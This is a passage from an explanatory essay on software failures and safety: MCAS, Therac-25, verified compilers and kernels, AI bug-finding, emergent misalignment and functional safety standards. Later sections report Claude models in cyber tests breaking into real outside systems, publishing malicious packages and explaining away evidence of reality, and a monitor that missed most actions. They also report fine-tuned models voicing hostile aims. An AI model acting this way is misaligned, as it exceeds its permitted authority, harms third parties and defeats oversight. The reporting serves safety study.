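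On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157. On both flights, a sensor wrongly reported a high angle of attack, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down in response.

Investigators disagree about some of the other causes. The NTSB, the US accident investigator, concluded that an object, most likely a bird, knocked the vane off the Ethiopian aircraft's sensor. Its French counterpart, the BEA (2023), accepted the Ethiopian finding about MCAS but wanted a fuller analysis of what the crew did before MCAS activated.

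### How MCAS gained authority

Boeing redesigned MCAS in 2016, raising the limits on how far it could move the stabiliser. The limit at high speeds barely changed, according to KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the official Indonesian investigation of the Lion Air crash. The increase therefore mattered most at lower speeds, such as those just after take-off.

Boeing had used simulator tests to rate how serious an unintended activation would be. It had rated the worst case at high speed as "Major", a level well below catastrophic, and the full movement at low speed as "Minor". The high-speed case seemed worse and had hardly changed, so Boeing kept the overall rating.

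That rating depended on Boeing's assumption that pilots would quickly notice the unintended movement and could recover by pulling back on the control column alone. Boeing also assumed that if the movement continued, they would recognise a familiar kind of fault and follow the usual procedure. These assumptions failed, according to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*. Boeing had not considered repeated false activations, and the Lion Air crew took longer to respond than the three seconds assumed in the official guidance Boeing had followed.

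In 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unintended activation in a simulator and found the result "catastrophic". The House Committee found that Boeing never shared this result with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, or with airlines and pilots.

### Who understood MCAS

MCAS followed explicit rules, and some people at Boeing understood them well enough to see the danger. In 2015, engineers raised concerns about MCAS's reliance on one sensor. In 2016, others questioned whether pilots could counteract repeated activations. Colleagues did not investigate these concerns thoroughly and sometimes dismissed them.

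The people who approved MCAS often knew less. The chief engineer for the 737 MAX programme was unfamiliar with both features when he approved the design. The FAA knew that MCAS existed, but an international review found that Boeing had given separate groups fragments of information about it, which made it hard for anyone to recognise what the system could do.

Pilots were in the worst position to understand MCAS. In 2013, Boeing employees had noted that emphasising MCAS as a new function might mean more certification work and training. Hours after senior managers approved the 2016 redesign, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the flight crew manual, and the FAA agreed. The NTSB points out that airlines did get information about MCAS after the first crash, four months before the second.

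MCAS was a very narrow program. It read a handful of measurements and moved only the stabiliser, in one direction, although this could send the aircraft into a dive. The pilots could in principle counter it with the control column and the switches that cut off the stabiliser's motor, but these limited MCAS's authority only if the pilots worked out what was happening in time. The Therac-25 operator could likewise have declined to continue the treatment, but the screen wrongly indicated that the patient had received almost no radiation.

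### When the software follows its instructions

The Therac-25's programmer made coding errors, but MCAS could cause a crash without any, because its designers had specified that it should push the nose down when the sensor reported a high angle. MCAS followed its detailed rules, but the House Committee found that it violated two of Boeing's broader requirements, that it not interfere with recovery from a dive and that it not interact with the piloting in an objectionable way.

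Nancy Leveson, a software safety researcher, has long argued that most computer-related accidents come from flawed requirements, such as a condition that nobody thought of. She and Turner make the same claim when they write that the Therac-25 was unusual because coding errors played a part. They give no count of accidents, so the claim is a judgement from experience, but the 737 MAX fits it well. Comparing code with its requirements can show that the programmers followed them, but not whether anyone considered what should happen when a bird breaks a sensor.

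Even in the Therac-25, the coding errors were only part of the problem. AECL had also chosen radiation sensors that read low when the dose was extremely high, and it relied on software alone to prevent some overdoses. Leveson and Turner conclude that safety is a property of the whole system, not of its software. For example, code that was safe enough in the Therac-20 was deadly when reused in the Therac-25.

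They also argue that engineers should treat software as a single component and never let one software error cause a catastrophe. A backup is less useful if it depends on the same kind of component as the system it backs up. In *The Therac-25*, written 30 years later, Leveson notes that software often controls the hardware backups engineers still use.

### Whether such accidents are inevitable

The sociologist Charles Perrow was more pessimistic. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that some systems will have serious accidents however carefully people build and run them. Their parts affect each other in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot easily see. The systems are also tightly coupled, so one event follows another too quickly for anyone to work out what is wrong and intervene. Small faults can then combine into a failure that no one foresaw, and extra safety devices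 may add new ways for parts to interact.

When the Tyler fault occurred, the Therac-25 took 0.3 seconds to shut off its beam, long enough to deliver a fatal dose. Boeing added MCAS to correct the 737 MAX's handling, and MCAS brought down two aircraft. KNKT found that the Lion Air malfunction set off interactions that the crew "did not understand or know how to resolve".

In both cases, someone had seen an important part of the danger but could not get the organisation to act on it, so the claim that no one foresees these failures fits less well. Boeing's engineers had identified the single sensor and the repeated activations years before the crashes. Soon after the first Therac-25 overdose, the hospital's physicist, Tim Still, asked AECL whether the machine could produce an electron beam without spreading it, and three days later AECL's engineers told him that it could not.

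The Therac-20 is also evidence against the most pessimistic reading of Perrow. Its protective circuits only had to detect that the beam was unsafe and keep it off. Their designers did not need to anticipate how students would edit a treatment, and the circuits did not need to interact with the software in any complicated way.

### What readable code was worth after the accidents

The best argument for readable software is that people could repair these faults once they knew the causes. AECL fixed the counter by setting the variable to the same nonzero number on each pass instead of adding one. Anyone who reads the change can see that the variable will never return to zero. KataGo's developers had no comparable way to tell which ring attacks their retraining would stop.

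Readability was less help in finding the faults. Hager found the Tyler error by watching what the machine did, which he could also have done with an opaque system. AECL found the counter error by examining the software, but only after an accident had shown where to look and a week of hardware checks had failed to explain it. Nobody has established which software errors, if any, caused the first three overdoses, though the Hamilton overdose may have had the same cause as the 1987 overdose in Yakima.

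Fixing one error also left the others in place. In February 1987, an official reviewing the machine at the FDA, which regulates medical devices in the US, wrote that his division could not find every way the software might fail, and that he was not convinced the known errors were the only dangerous ones. The FDA insisted on a hardware interlock for the turntable. AECL also added a circuit that stopped the beam after a single dangerous pulse, whatever the software was doing.

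The 737 MAX's most obvious flaw was easy to describe and did not require a new theory of how MCAS worked. Suppose that each sensor gives a falsely high reading on one flight in 100,000. A system that trusts one sensor will then receive a false alarm on one flight in 100,000. If it acts only when both sensors agree, and they fail independently, that falls to

$$\left(\frac{1}{100{,}000}\right)^2 = \frac{1}{10 \text{ billion}} .$$

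The true improvement would be smaller, because a flock of birds could damage both sensors at once. Regulators grounded the 737 MAX for 20 months while they and Boeing changed the aircraft, according to Flightradar24.

Engineers who understood the danger could also require two sensors to agree before an opaque controller acted, or put a guard such as the Therac-25's new circuit between the controller and the beam. Readable code made the known errors much easier to remove for good, while the hardware protected against errors that nobody had found. Leveson and Turner quote the FDA's Ed Miller as saying after the final repairs that he could not be certain all the software problems were gone, but was confident that the added safety features would prevent another catastrophe.

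## Verified software and the flaws left in readable code

The Therac-25's engineers could at any time have read the line of code that sent its counter back to zero, but they found it only after a fatal overdose. Code can be readable for years without anyone checking it. People have examined some code closely for faults, and they have proved that a much smaller amount meets its specification. Close examination can still miss faults, whereas a proof covers every input in its stated range, as long as its assumptions hold.

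### A compiler that cannot mistranslate

A compiler translates the code programmers write into instructions for a processor. If it makes a mistake, a correct program becomes faulty, and rereading the original code won't show why.

CompCert is a compiler for C, a language common in safety-critical software. Leroy, in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler*, sets out what its proof guarantees. Let $S$ be the original program, $C$ the compiled one, and $B$ a behaviour, which includes everything the program reads and writes and whether it ever stops. Then

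$$S \text{ has behaviour } B, \text{ and } B \text{ is not an error} \;\Rightarrow\; C \text{ has behaviour } B .$$

If CompCert accepts a program, it guarantees that the translation does exactly what the original does, unless the original makes errors such as reading past the end of a list. The guarantee allows CompCert to reject programs, so a compiler that rejected every program would also satisfy it.

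CompCert splits compilation into 14 steps, each with its own proof. One step decides which values to keep in the processor's few fast storage slots, and two values needed at the same time must never share a slot. Good methods for this are hard to prove correct, so CompCert uses ordinary unverified code to propose an arrangement. A small verified program then checks the proposal and stops the compilation if it finds a clash. Because this checker acts as a guard, the guarantee would hold even if an opaque neural network made the proposals.

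### A kernel that runs anything

An operating system's kernel has unrestricted access to the hardware, so one mistake in it can undermine every program on the machine. *seL4* (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009) reports a proof that the C code of a small kernel does only what its specification allows. The kernel therefore never crashes or gets stuck in a loop, even when malicious programs run on it.

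The verified aircraft networks had five inputs, but seL4 accepts requests from any program, in any order. The proof handles this with invariants, statements that stay true while the kernel runs. One is that every reference the kernel might use points to an object of the right type. If an invariant holds at the start and every operation preserves it, it holds however long the system runs. Klein and colleagues proved more than 150 invariants.

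| | CompCert | seL4 |
|---|---|---|
| What the proof shows | Compiled code behaves like the original | C code follows the specification |
| Length | 42,000 lines, including the compiler | 200,000 lines |
| Labour | About 3 person-years | About 20 person-years, 11 of them specific to seL4 |
| What it assumes | The formal definitions of C and of the processor's language, the unverified first and last stages, and the proof tools | The compiler, the hardware, and about 1,800 lines of assembly and start-up code |

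Designing and writing seL4 took only 2.2 person-years. Klein and colleagues expected a second kernel of this kind to need six person-years of proof, because they could reuse their tools. The seL4 project has since extended its proof to the machine code in some versions, so the proof for those versions no longer assumes that the compiler is correct. CompCert had grown to about 100,000 lines and six person-years by 2018, according to Portland State University's *Formal Verification of Compilers*.

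Before the verification of the C code began in earnest, students had used the kernel in several projects and engineers had started adapting it to another processor. That work exposed 16 defects, and the verification exposed another 144. Many were typos or misreadings of the specification, and many could crash the kernel or open a security hole. For example, the hardware returns 255 when no device needs attention. Most of the code allowed for this, but one line checked for zero instead. People had missed the 144 defects even though the kernel had only 8,700 lines of C and its programmers knew that colleagues were going to verify it.

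### Where verified systems still fail

Yang, Chen and colleagues spent three years testing compilers with random programs for *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011). They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the outputs. If one compiler's program gave a different output from the majority, that compiler was probably wrong, although this method misses any mistake that all the compilers share.

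"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" reports more than 325 bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, two widely used compilers whose code anyone can read. Every compiler tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. One version of GCC compiled a comparison of 1 with 255 into code that treated 1 as larger.

CompCert had bugs too. Six mistranslations came from its unverified first stage. Two other errors came from a gap in its formal description of the processor, but the assembler, which runs after CompCert, caught them. CompCert's main developer then extended the proof to more of the first stage. Yang and colleagues tested the newer version for about six years of processor time and found no mistranslations.

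Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three verified systems that keep copies of data consistent across several servers. They found 16 bugs:

| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the verified part to the network and disk | 11 | A server crashed if a request arrived in pieces |
| Verification tools | 3 | A tool could accept an incorrect program |
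| Specifications | 2 | One did not rule out carrying out the same request twice |

Fonseca and colleagues searched for more than eight months and looked specifically for errors in the verified protocols, the rules by which the servers coordinate, but found none. Mature unverified systems have many such errors. Three research prototypes are a small sample, but knowing where the bugs were is useful. The connecting code, specifications and auxiliary tools typically came to only a few hundred lines, so they built tests for those parts, and these tests detected 13 of the 16 bugs.

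The seL4 project has reported no case of verified code failing to meet its specification in more than 15 years of use, but it has reported small defects in every kind of unverified code that the kernel depends on.

A proof brings the failure rate of the verified part close to zero, if failure means departing from the specification. It does not prevent failures caused by a bad requirement, such as MCAS's reliance on one sensor.

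seL4 can also reduce severity. In some versions, a further proof shows that programs cannot change each other's data without permission, provided that engineers set the permissions correctly. An engineer could run an opaque network on seL4 and know which parts of the computer it could not alter. The network could still do harm through the outputs it was allowed to send, such as a wrong turn for an aircraft.

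### Too many paths to follow

Part of the reason why readers miss so much is the number of routes through a program. Each "if" sends the computer one way or another, and Symons and Horner (2014), in *Software Intensive Science*, estimate that real programs have about one such branch every ten lines. If each branch doubles the number of routes, a program of $M$ lines has

$$2^{M/10}$$

possible paths. For 1,000 lines, that is $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$. Testing one path a second would take about $10^{13}$ times the age of the universe. Symons and Horner put the practical limit for testing every path at around 300 lines. They round the number of paths at that length down to 100 million. It is really about a billion, which would take 34 years, but the correction lowers the limit by only about 30 lines because every ten lines double the work.

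The formula is rough because some combinations of branches can never occur, while loops can add many more paths. But Yang and colleagues' results suggest that some faults appear only in certain combinations. When they added 10,000 of their random programs to GCC's own tests, the share of GCC's lines that the tests ran rose only from 75.1% to 75.6%. Random programs had exposed dozens of bugs in GCC, so the standard tests probably already ran the lines containing many of those bugs, but not in the combinations that caused the failures.

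Symons and Horner conclude that, in general, nobody can know how errors are distributed in software longer than a few hundred lines. They argue that even ordinary statistical methods fail, because branching violates their assumptions. This second claim goes too far, because the $3/n$ rule concerns failures per use and so, under its usual conditions, works however many paths a program has.

Proof is the other way around the problem, because it doesn't require going through every path one by one. By the same formula, the roughly 7,500 verified lines of seL4 have about $10^{226}$ paths. Klein and colleagues designed the kernel to be easy to verify. For example, they kept interrupts mostly switched off while it was running, which left far fewer orders of events to consider. Symons and Horner expected that showing that a program fits a well-understood model would generally take about as long as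 testing every path, and that may still be true of most existing software.

Narrow scope helps if engineers use it to keep the code simple. Symons and Horner point out that makers of typical pacemakers deliberately give the software very few paths. Experimental pacemakers that doctors can control over the internet have far too many paths to test, though they do the same job for the heart.

### What nobody had looked for

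A reader can spot a typo without following $10^{30}$ paths, but only by reading the code that contains it. Bash, the program that interprets typed commands on many Linux computers, contained a serious flaw called Shellshock for about 25 years before its discovery in 2014, even though anyone could have read the code. DCOD's *Vulnérabilités* (2026) notes that in July 2026 researchers revealed a 13-year-old weakness in Secure Boot, Microsoft's protection against malicious software when a computer starts.

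AI has made it much easier to look for flaws in code. Clubic's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (2026) reports that organisations recorded more than 100,000 new software vulnerabilities between January and mid-November 2026, over twice the total for 2025. A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could exploit, so these figures mainly concern misuse. But some of the same mistakes, such as writing to the wrong part of memory, can also crash a program without an attack. The totals also give some idea of how many flaws people had overlooked.

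The security company VulnCheck, which made the count, believes that researchers found most of the flaws with AI. This is hard to confirm, because Poireault (2026) reports in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* that only 1,061 vulnerabilities were directly attributed to AI-assisted discovery in the first half of the year. Help Net Security (2026) explains in *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* that some of the increase also comes from better record-keeping and the growing amount of software. The forecast of 66,000, made in June, was far too low by November.

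Figures for individual products are more convincing, because they compare the same software over time. Google fixed 433 vulnerabilities in one update of its Chrome browser in 2026, compared with 11 in the equivalent update a year earlier (Business Standard, *AI tools uncover record software flaws in tech sector, shows database*, 2026). Google had reported 401 of the 433 itself. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October alone, more than in all of 2020, and credits language models for the volume, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026). Microsoft's engineers have always been able to read the Windows code, though outsiders can't read most of it.

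Few of these flaws have done known damage. VulnCheck finds that attackers exploit about 1.4% of recorded vulnerabilities, a share that has stayed steady. But a harmless flaw can become harmful once someone looks for it, as happened with KataGo's weakness with rings when someone trained an attacker to find it.

### Cheaper inspection and cheaper proof

Tom's Guide's *Microsoft just patched a record 1,400+ flaws* (2026) describes a Microsoft system that sends the company's code through a series of AI agents, which look for flaws and weed out false alarms before engineers see the results. Mozilla engineers connected Anthropic's models to their existing tests for the Firefox browser and fixed 271 bugs for a single release.

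People still have to check what an inspection finds. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, stopped paying rewards for bug reports in January because AI-generated reports were overwhelming the team. Repairs can also cause new problems. After Microsoft fixed more than 1,000 flaws in September, it had to issue an emergency update to repair what the fixes had broken.

AI-written proofs avoid part of this bottleneck. A maintainer has to investigate a mistaken bug report, but a proof checker automatically rejects a mistaken proof, whether a person or a language model wrote it. AI-written proofs could also save a lot of labour. At seL4's rate of 11 person-years for about 7,500 lines, a 100,000-line program would need roughly 150 person-years, even if the effort per line stayed the same. Few organisations would pay for that, but many might pay for verification if language models,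 which can now write such proofs, did most of the work. Programmers could then prove each repair correct before releasing it.

Someone would still have to decide what to prove. seL4's specification is about a third as long as its C code and uses simpler concepts, so it is easier to review, but a mistake in it would carry over into the kernel. The proof also has to apply to the program that people run. Antithesis' *Finding bugs in Raft implementations* warns that programmers, human or AI, can introduce errors when they turn a formally specified design like Raft, a method for coordinating servers, into code. Antithesis sells testing, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but Fonseca and colleagues also found most of their bugs where verified code depended on unproved assumptions.

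### Why trained networks benefit less

An AI system that inspects ordinary code can compare each part with its apparent purpose. A variable called "dose" should hold a dose, and a check for "no interrupt" should use the value the hardware actually sends. When the system finds a mismatch, it can point to the line and often write a test that makes the program fail. A programmer can then change only that line.

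A trained network has no lines that someone wrote for a purpose. Cammarata's AI tools can label neurons in a language model by what they respond to, but not by what they should respond to, so there is often nothing to compare the labels with. Flaws are also harder to repair, because retraining changes many weights at once and may not stop similar failures, as with KataGo's rings.

The same difference affects proof. Yang and colleagues note that programmers often haven't written a precise specification even for parts of a compiler. But they do know what those parts should do, and could write it down with enough effort. Developers often train a network because nobody can state the rule, so better proof-writing would help most with exceptions such as the aircraft networks.

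AI can still help test networks, since a program can search for inputs that make them fail, as the Go attackers did. Even when code is easy to inspect, inspection may not keep up now that programs are so easy to write. Help Net Security warns that AI assistants now produce large numbers of throwaway applications, often with flaws that no vulnerability database records. People could read every line of these programs, but probably nobody will do so for many of them.

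## General models given a narrow task

Engineers built KataGo, AlphaFold and MCAS for one job each. Many companies now start with a general language model instead and give it one job, either by writing instructions in its prompt or by fine-tuning it (training it further on examples of that job). A customer-service assistant made this way still accepts any text and can produce any text, though it may look as narrow as a chess engine.

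### What 6,000 pieces of insecure code did

*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) gives the best-known evidence that narrow training can have broad effects. The team first released the result in February 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that had a security flaw and no comment. The requests never mentioned security.

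The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new requests, as expected. Unexpectedly, its behavior also changed on other subjects. The team asked it eight open questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and another model graded the answers for harm. About 20% were misaligned, meaning hostile or harmful in ways the original model's answers never were. In some answers it said that AIs should enslave humans, and in one it suggested a hitman to a user who was tired of her husband. The rate was about 50% with the newer GPT-4.1, while weaker models hardly showed the effect. The researchers call it emergent misalignment.

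They compared the result with three other kinds of fine-tuning:

- the same coding requests, answered with secure code
- examples that taught the model to comply with harmful requests
- the same insecure code, but with requests that openly asked for it, for instance to teach a class

None of these had a similar effect. The classroom version is the most informative because the code was identical. Betley and colleagues suggest that the model picks up the intent an answer implies, and that adding a flaw to someone's program without telling them implies bad intent.

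Training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or even number sequences written by a model told to be evil has also produced the effect, so code is not essential. A model without the safety training that companies give their chatbots showed the effect too, so it does not depend on that training. Because this model answered every question with code, the researchers put their questions inside a small web program, and the code it wrote contained misaligned statements. Restricting a model to writing code therefore limits its outputs only weakly, because code can contain any text.

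Developers want to keep the narrow skill without the side effect. Betley and colleagues checked a smaller model every ten training steps and found no simple stopping point that would achieve this. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different training schedules in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* and found no strong run that learned the narrow task equally well while staying better aligned.

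The exact percentages deserve some caution. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out that a single misalignment rate depends on the grader, the cut-off and the choice of questions. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that the effect is sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the training data. But the basic finding seems secure, because many teams have reproduced the effect in many models.

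### Fixes that pass the usual tests

Mixing good examples with the bad ones can still leave a model misaligned on prompts that resemble the bad ones. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversation. Even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of answers to the standard questions were misaligned. The rate was 25% when the team asked the same questions with an instruction to format the answer as a Python string, which resembles the training data.

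The standard questions don't contain the cue, so they reveal almost nothing about how the model responds to it. KataGo had the same problem with rings. A chatbot that received the cue in one prompt in 100 would give a misaligned answer about once in 400 prompts, but a product that put every request in the cue's format would do so once in four. A narrow assignment can therefore raise a fine-tuned model's failure rate by keeping the inputs close to the training data.

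Other cues were less technical. After training on recipes, 20% of them for poisonous fish dishes and the rest harmless, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time to a user bored on a fishing trip, but never to a user bored on a road trip. GPT-4.1 models trained on the classroom version of the insecure code also responded to a cue, giving misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the question came with a similar educational excuse, although GPT-4o models rarely did.

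Training on good examples afterwards worked better. After 10,000 of them, the rate with the Python format fell to 0.41%, still about ten times the rate without that format.

### Where partial understanding helped

A team at OpenAI looked for the cause inside GPT-4o. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, used a sparse autoencoder, the same kind of tool that researchers applied to protein models, to break the model's activity into 2.1 million features. They proceeded in three steps:

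1. They compared each feature's activity before and after fine-tuning on bad data, and kept the 1,000 that had risen most.
2. They strengthened each of these in the original GPT-4o to see whether it caused misaligned answers, and kept the ten that did so most strongly.
3. They weakened those ten in the misaligned models to see whether the misalignment went away, and read the texts on which each was most active to work out what it represented.

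The strongest feature was most active on the speech of morally dubious characters, so the team named it the "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original model give misaligned answers, and weakening it suppressed them in the fine-tuned models. A plausible explanation of the whole effect is that fine-tuning strengthens one of the many characters the model learned to imitate from its original training text. Imitating a character who gives bad advice makes the bad examples easier to predict, and the model then answers questions about everything else as that character too.

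A developer could have used this explanation to stop a training run that looked clean in the team's behavioural tests, by monitoring the toxic persona feature. The feature was already clearly more active when 5% of a data set was malicious code or bad health advice, but the tests only detected misalignment once 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad.

*Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar monitor. It tracks seven directions in a model's internal activity, for traits such as honesty and power-seeking, and uses them to estimate how often the model would give misaligned answers. In a test on 468 snapshots from training runs on data the monitor had not seen, it missed about 4 of the 217 dangerous snapshots and raised about 5 false alarms on the other 251. In 20 of 24 dangerous runs, the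 alarm came no later than the bad behaviour. Nghiem and colleagues warn that the monitor may need recalibrating for a different model or training method.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) also used such features to reverse the misalignment. They fine-tuned four open models on subtly harmful advice, which produced misalignment rates of 17% to 35%. Adjusting a single feature lowered the rate to about 1% in the best cases. They measured each rate on 240 answers, so 1% is only two or three answers, but the improvement is far too large to be chance.

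In this case, partial understanding lowered a failure rate. It was enough because the researchers only needed to find a feature that rose with the misbehaviour and helped to cause it. The result gives no guarantee about failures that work through other features, for the same reason that partial explanations gave weak guarantees for very small networks. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI also acknowledge that their case was easy, because they already knew what misbehaviour to look for, it was common, and the fine-tuning was brief.

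Later attempts had less clear results. Only 20% of the features that Vetter and colleagues chose as plausible causes of misalignment produced it, and some of the most effective at causing it were poor at reversing it. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports a reduction in misalignment from 40.7% to between 20.8% and 24.2% in a larger model.

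Intervening during fine-tuning gives still more mixed results. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) reports that removing known internal directions while the model trains cut misalignment from insecure code about tenfold in one model and sixfold in another. But *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) found that pushing a model away from the harmful direction during training raised misalignment from about 24% to 51%, the opposite of what an engineer would expect if misalignment simply came from a bad character. That experiment used a small model and a single run in each condition, so the result may not generalise.

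The easiest repair required no knowledge of the model's features. Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o model trained on insecure code and trained it further on 120 examples of secure code, after which 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. They tested it with ordinary prompts, though, and Dubiński and colleagues later showed that such prompts can miss remaining misalignment.

### Bounded tests, real break-ins

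A developer can narrow a model's task with instructions instead of changing its weights through fine-tuning. Companies set up most tests of what models can do this way. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models given such a task broke into real systems. Each test was a fictional exercise in which the model had to retrieve a hidden piece of text from a target machine. According to the prompts, there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

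Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name was similar to the fictional target's. An internal research model entered other organisations' accounts and stopped after recognising that they were real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it could not abort its task.

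Anthropic found that the models had no goals beyond the exercise, and it found no coordination between them and no attempt to hide what they had done. Their narrow goal therefore did not limit the consequences of their actions.

A system can be narrow in its training task, inputs, outputs or connected authority, and these tests relied entirely on narrow authority. The models had broad training, could read whatever they came across and could issue almost any command. The only safeguard meant to stop those commands from affecting anyone was a closed network, but the network was not actually closed. The assignment was also less narrow than it sounds, because none of the prompts stated which systems were part of the exercise.

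Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found only seven runs of this kind, or about one in 69 million. That low rate is reassuring only if many of the runs had an open connection and a task that gave the model a reason to use it. When Anthropic recreated those conditions in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time.

Anthropic at first attributed the incidents mainly to operational failure, because the models repeatedly wrote in their reasoning that the internet was simulated. It now also blames the models. Mythos 5 explained away strong evidence that its surroundings were real, and clearer evidence did little to change its actions until that evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company and attacked anyway, assuming the company was part of the exercise.

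Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, took the harmful action in about 30% of simulated runs, down from 80%. Anthropic thinks part of the improvement comes from training exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible. That rate would still be far too high if the connection were open, but Anthropic believes isolating the tests properly would have prevented all four incidents.

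Isolation can also fail, and a capable model may be the cause. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) notes that, shortly before the first disclosure, OpenAI had reported that several of its models broke out of an isolated test environment. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet after the testers had deliberately given it access.

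Monitoring by another AI model adds a safeguard, but the monitor is not a guard in the strict sense because nobody can check it the way an engineer checks a circuit. One of Anthropic's monitors would have flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions during the incident, because it accepted the transcript's reasoning that the environment was simulated. With that reasoning removed, it flagged about half. The Therac-20's circuits did not have this weakness because they measured the beam and ignored what the software reported.

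### Removing an ability or discouraging its use

Developers can make a general model narrower in several ways, which differ in whether they remove the unwanted ability or only make it less likely to appear.

| Method | What it takes away | What can bring the ability back |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions or safety training | Nothing, but the behaviour becomes less likely | An unusual prompt or a little more training |
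| Restricted tools | Connected authority | A configuration error or a breakout |
| Removing training material | Some knowledge and skill | A search tool or more training |
| Unlearning after training | Often little beyond easy access to the knowledge | A little more training |
| Distillation into a small model | Whatever the small model never learns | More training |

Restricting a model's tools leaves its abilities unchanged but limits how it can use them. If a support assistant can look up orders but has no command for issuing refunds, no prompt can make it issue one. TechInformed reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre recommends this principle, known as least privilege, for AI agents. Restricting tools is the most direct way to make accidents less severe, provided something outside the model enforces the restriction.

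Removing training material is a deeper restriction, and one company has measured its effect on a leading model. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights anyone can download. Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the texts used partway through training and from the reinforcement learning tasks, but kept general coding, according to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*. The model scored 81.0% on the company's test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*.

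The filtered model failed 19% of tasks instead of 9.5%, but it kept about nine-tenths of the measured ability and still beat its predecessor. Most of the ability probably remained because finding flaws in programs depends heavily on understanding them, which Moonshot wanted the model to do. If such a model misbehaved in an unsecured test, the filtering would make a break-in somewhat less likely to succeed but would not make a successful one less harmful.

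Filtering training data probably works better for specific facts than for skills that overlap with useful ones. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) found that filtering effectively kept knowledge related to biological threats out of a model, but the model could still use such information when someone supplied it, for example through a search tool. Connecting a filtered model to the internet therefore removes part of the protection.

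To find out whether an ability is gone, researchers try to train it back in. This imitates a deliberate attacker, so it tests for misuse, but it also shows whether the knowledge was still there. *Deep Ignorance* notes that safety training has struggled to withstand more than a few dozen steps of such retraining. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, report that retraining can also quickly undo unlearning, in which developers train a finished model to lose particular knowledge. Filtering holds up better, and actively suppressing the knowledge during the original training holds up better still. In their tests, which used medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in, a billion-parameter model trained with suppression needed over 20 times as much retraining text to catch up with an unfiltered model as one trained with filtering alone.

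Distillation trains a small model to imitate a larger one. If a developer limits the imitation to one task, the small model never learns most of what the larger one can do. But *On the creation of narrow AI* (2025) shows why a narrow skill can be hard to separate from the rest. In experiments on an artificial task, networks sometimes had to train on a broad range of problems to learn a narrow skill, because that skill built on simpler ones. Skills are also often spread across a network, so engineers can't simply extract the part they want.

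A small model can copy faults along with the skill. The number sequences that made GPT-4o misaligned came from a model instructed to be evil, and the training data contained only the numbers. Some numbers, such as 666, had obvious bad associations, but Vetter and colleagues cite work in which traits passed through data with no apparent connection to those traits.

Distillation limits the severity of failures most reliably when the developer also restricts the outputs. Suppose a company needs to sort incoming emails into five folders. It could train a small network with only five possible outputs on a large model's choices, much as engineers trained the aircraft networks on a table. The network might inherit the large model's sorting mistakes, and people might be unable to explain them, but it could not write a hostile reply or attack another computer.

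## Safety standards that grade use and technology separately

Long before they used neural networks, engineers were limiting the harm that one faulty part in a factory machine, train or chemical plant could do to people. Their field, functional safety, deals with safety functions, which bring equipment into a safe state or keep it there. For example, a switch stops a saw when someone opens its cover.

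*Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (ISO/IEC, 2024), a report from two international standards bodies usually called TR 5469, extends this approach to AI. It has one scale for how much influence an AI component has on a safety function and another for how well engineers can assure the technology inside the component. The Bureau of Indian Standards adopted the text unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024).

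### From severity to a required failure rate

The general standard for electronic safety functions, including their software, is IEC 61508. It turns severity and probability, the two factors of risk, into a required failure rate. In practice, engineers decide how often they could tolerate a particular accident, with a lower rate for worse accidents. They also estimate how often the dangerous situation would arise. The safety function may then fail, each time it is needed, with a probability of at most

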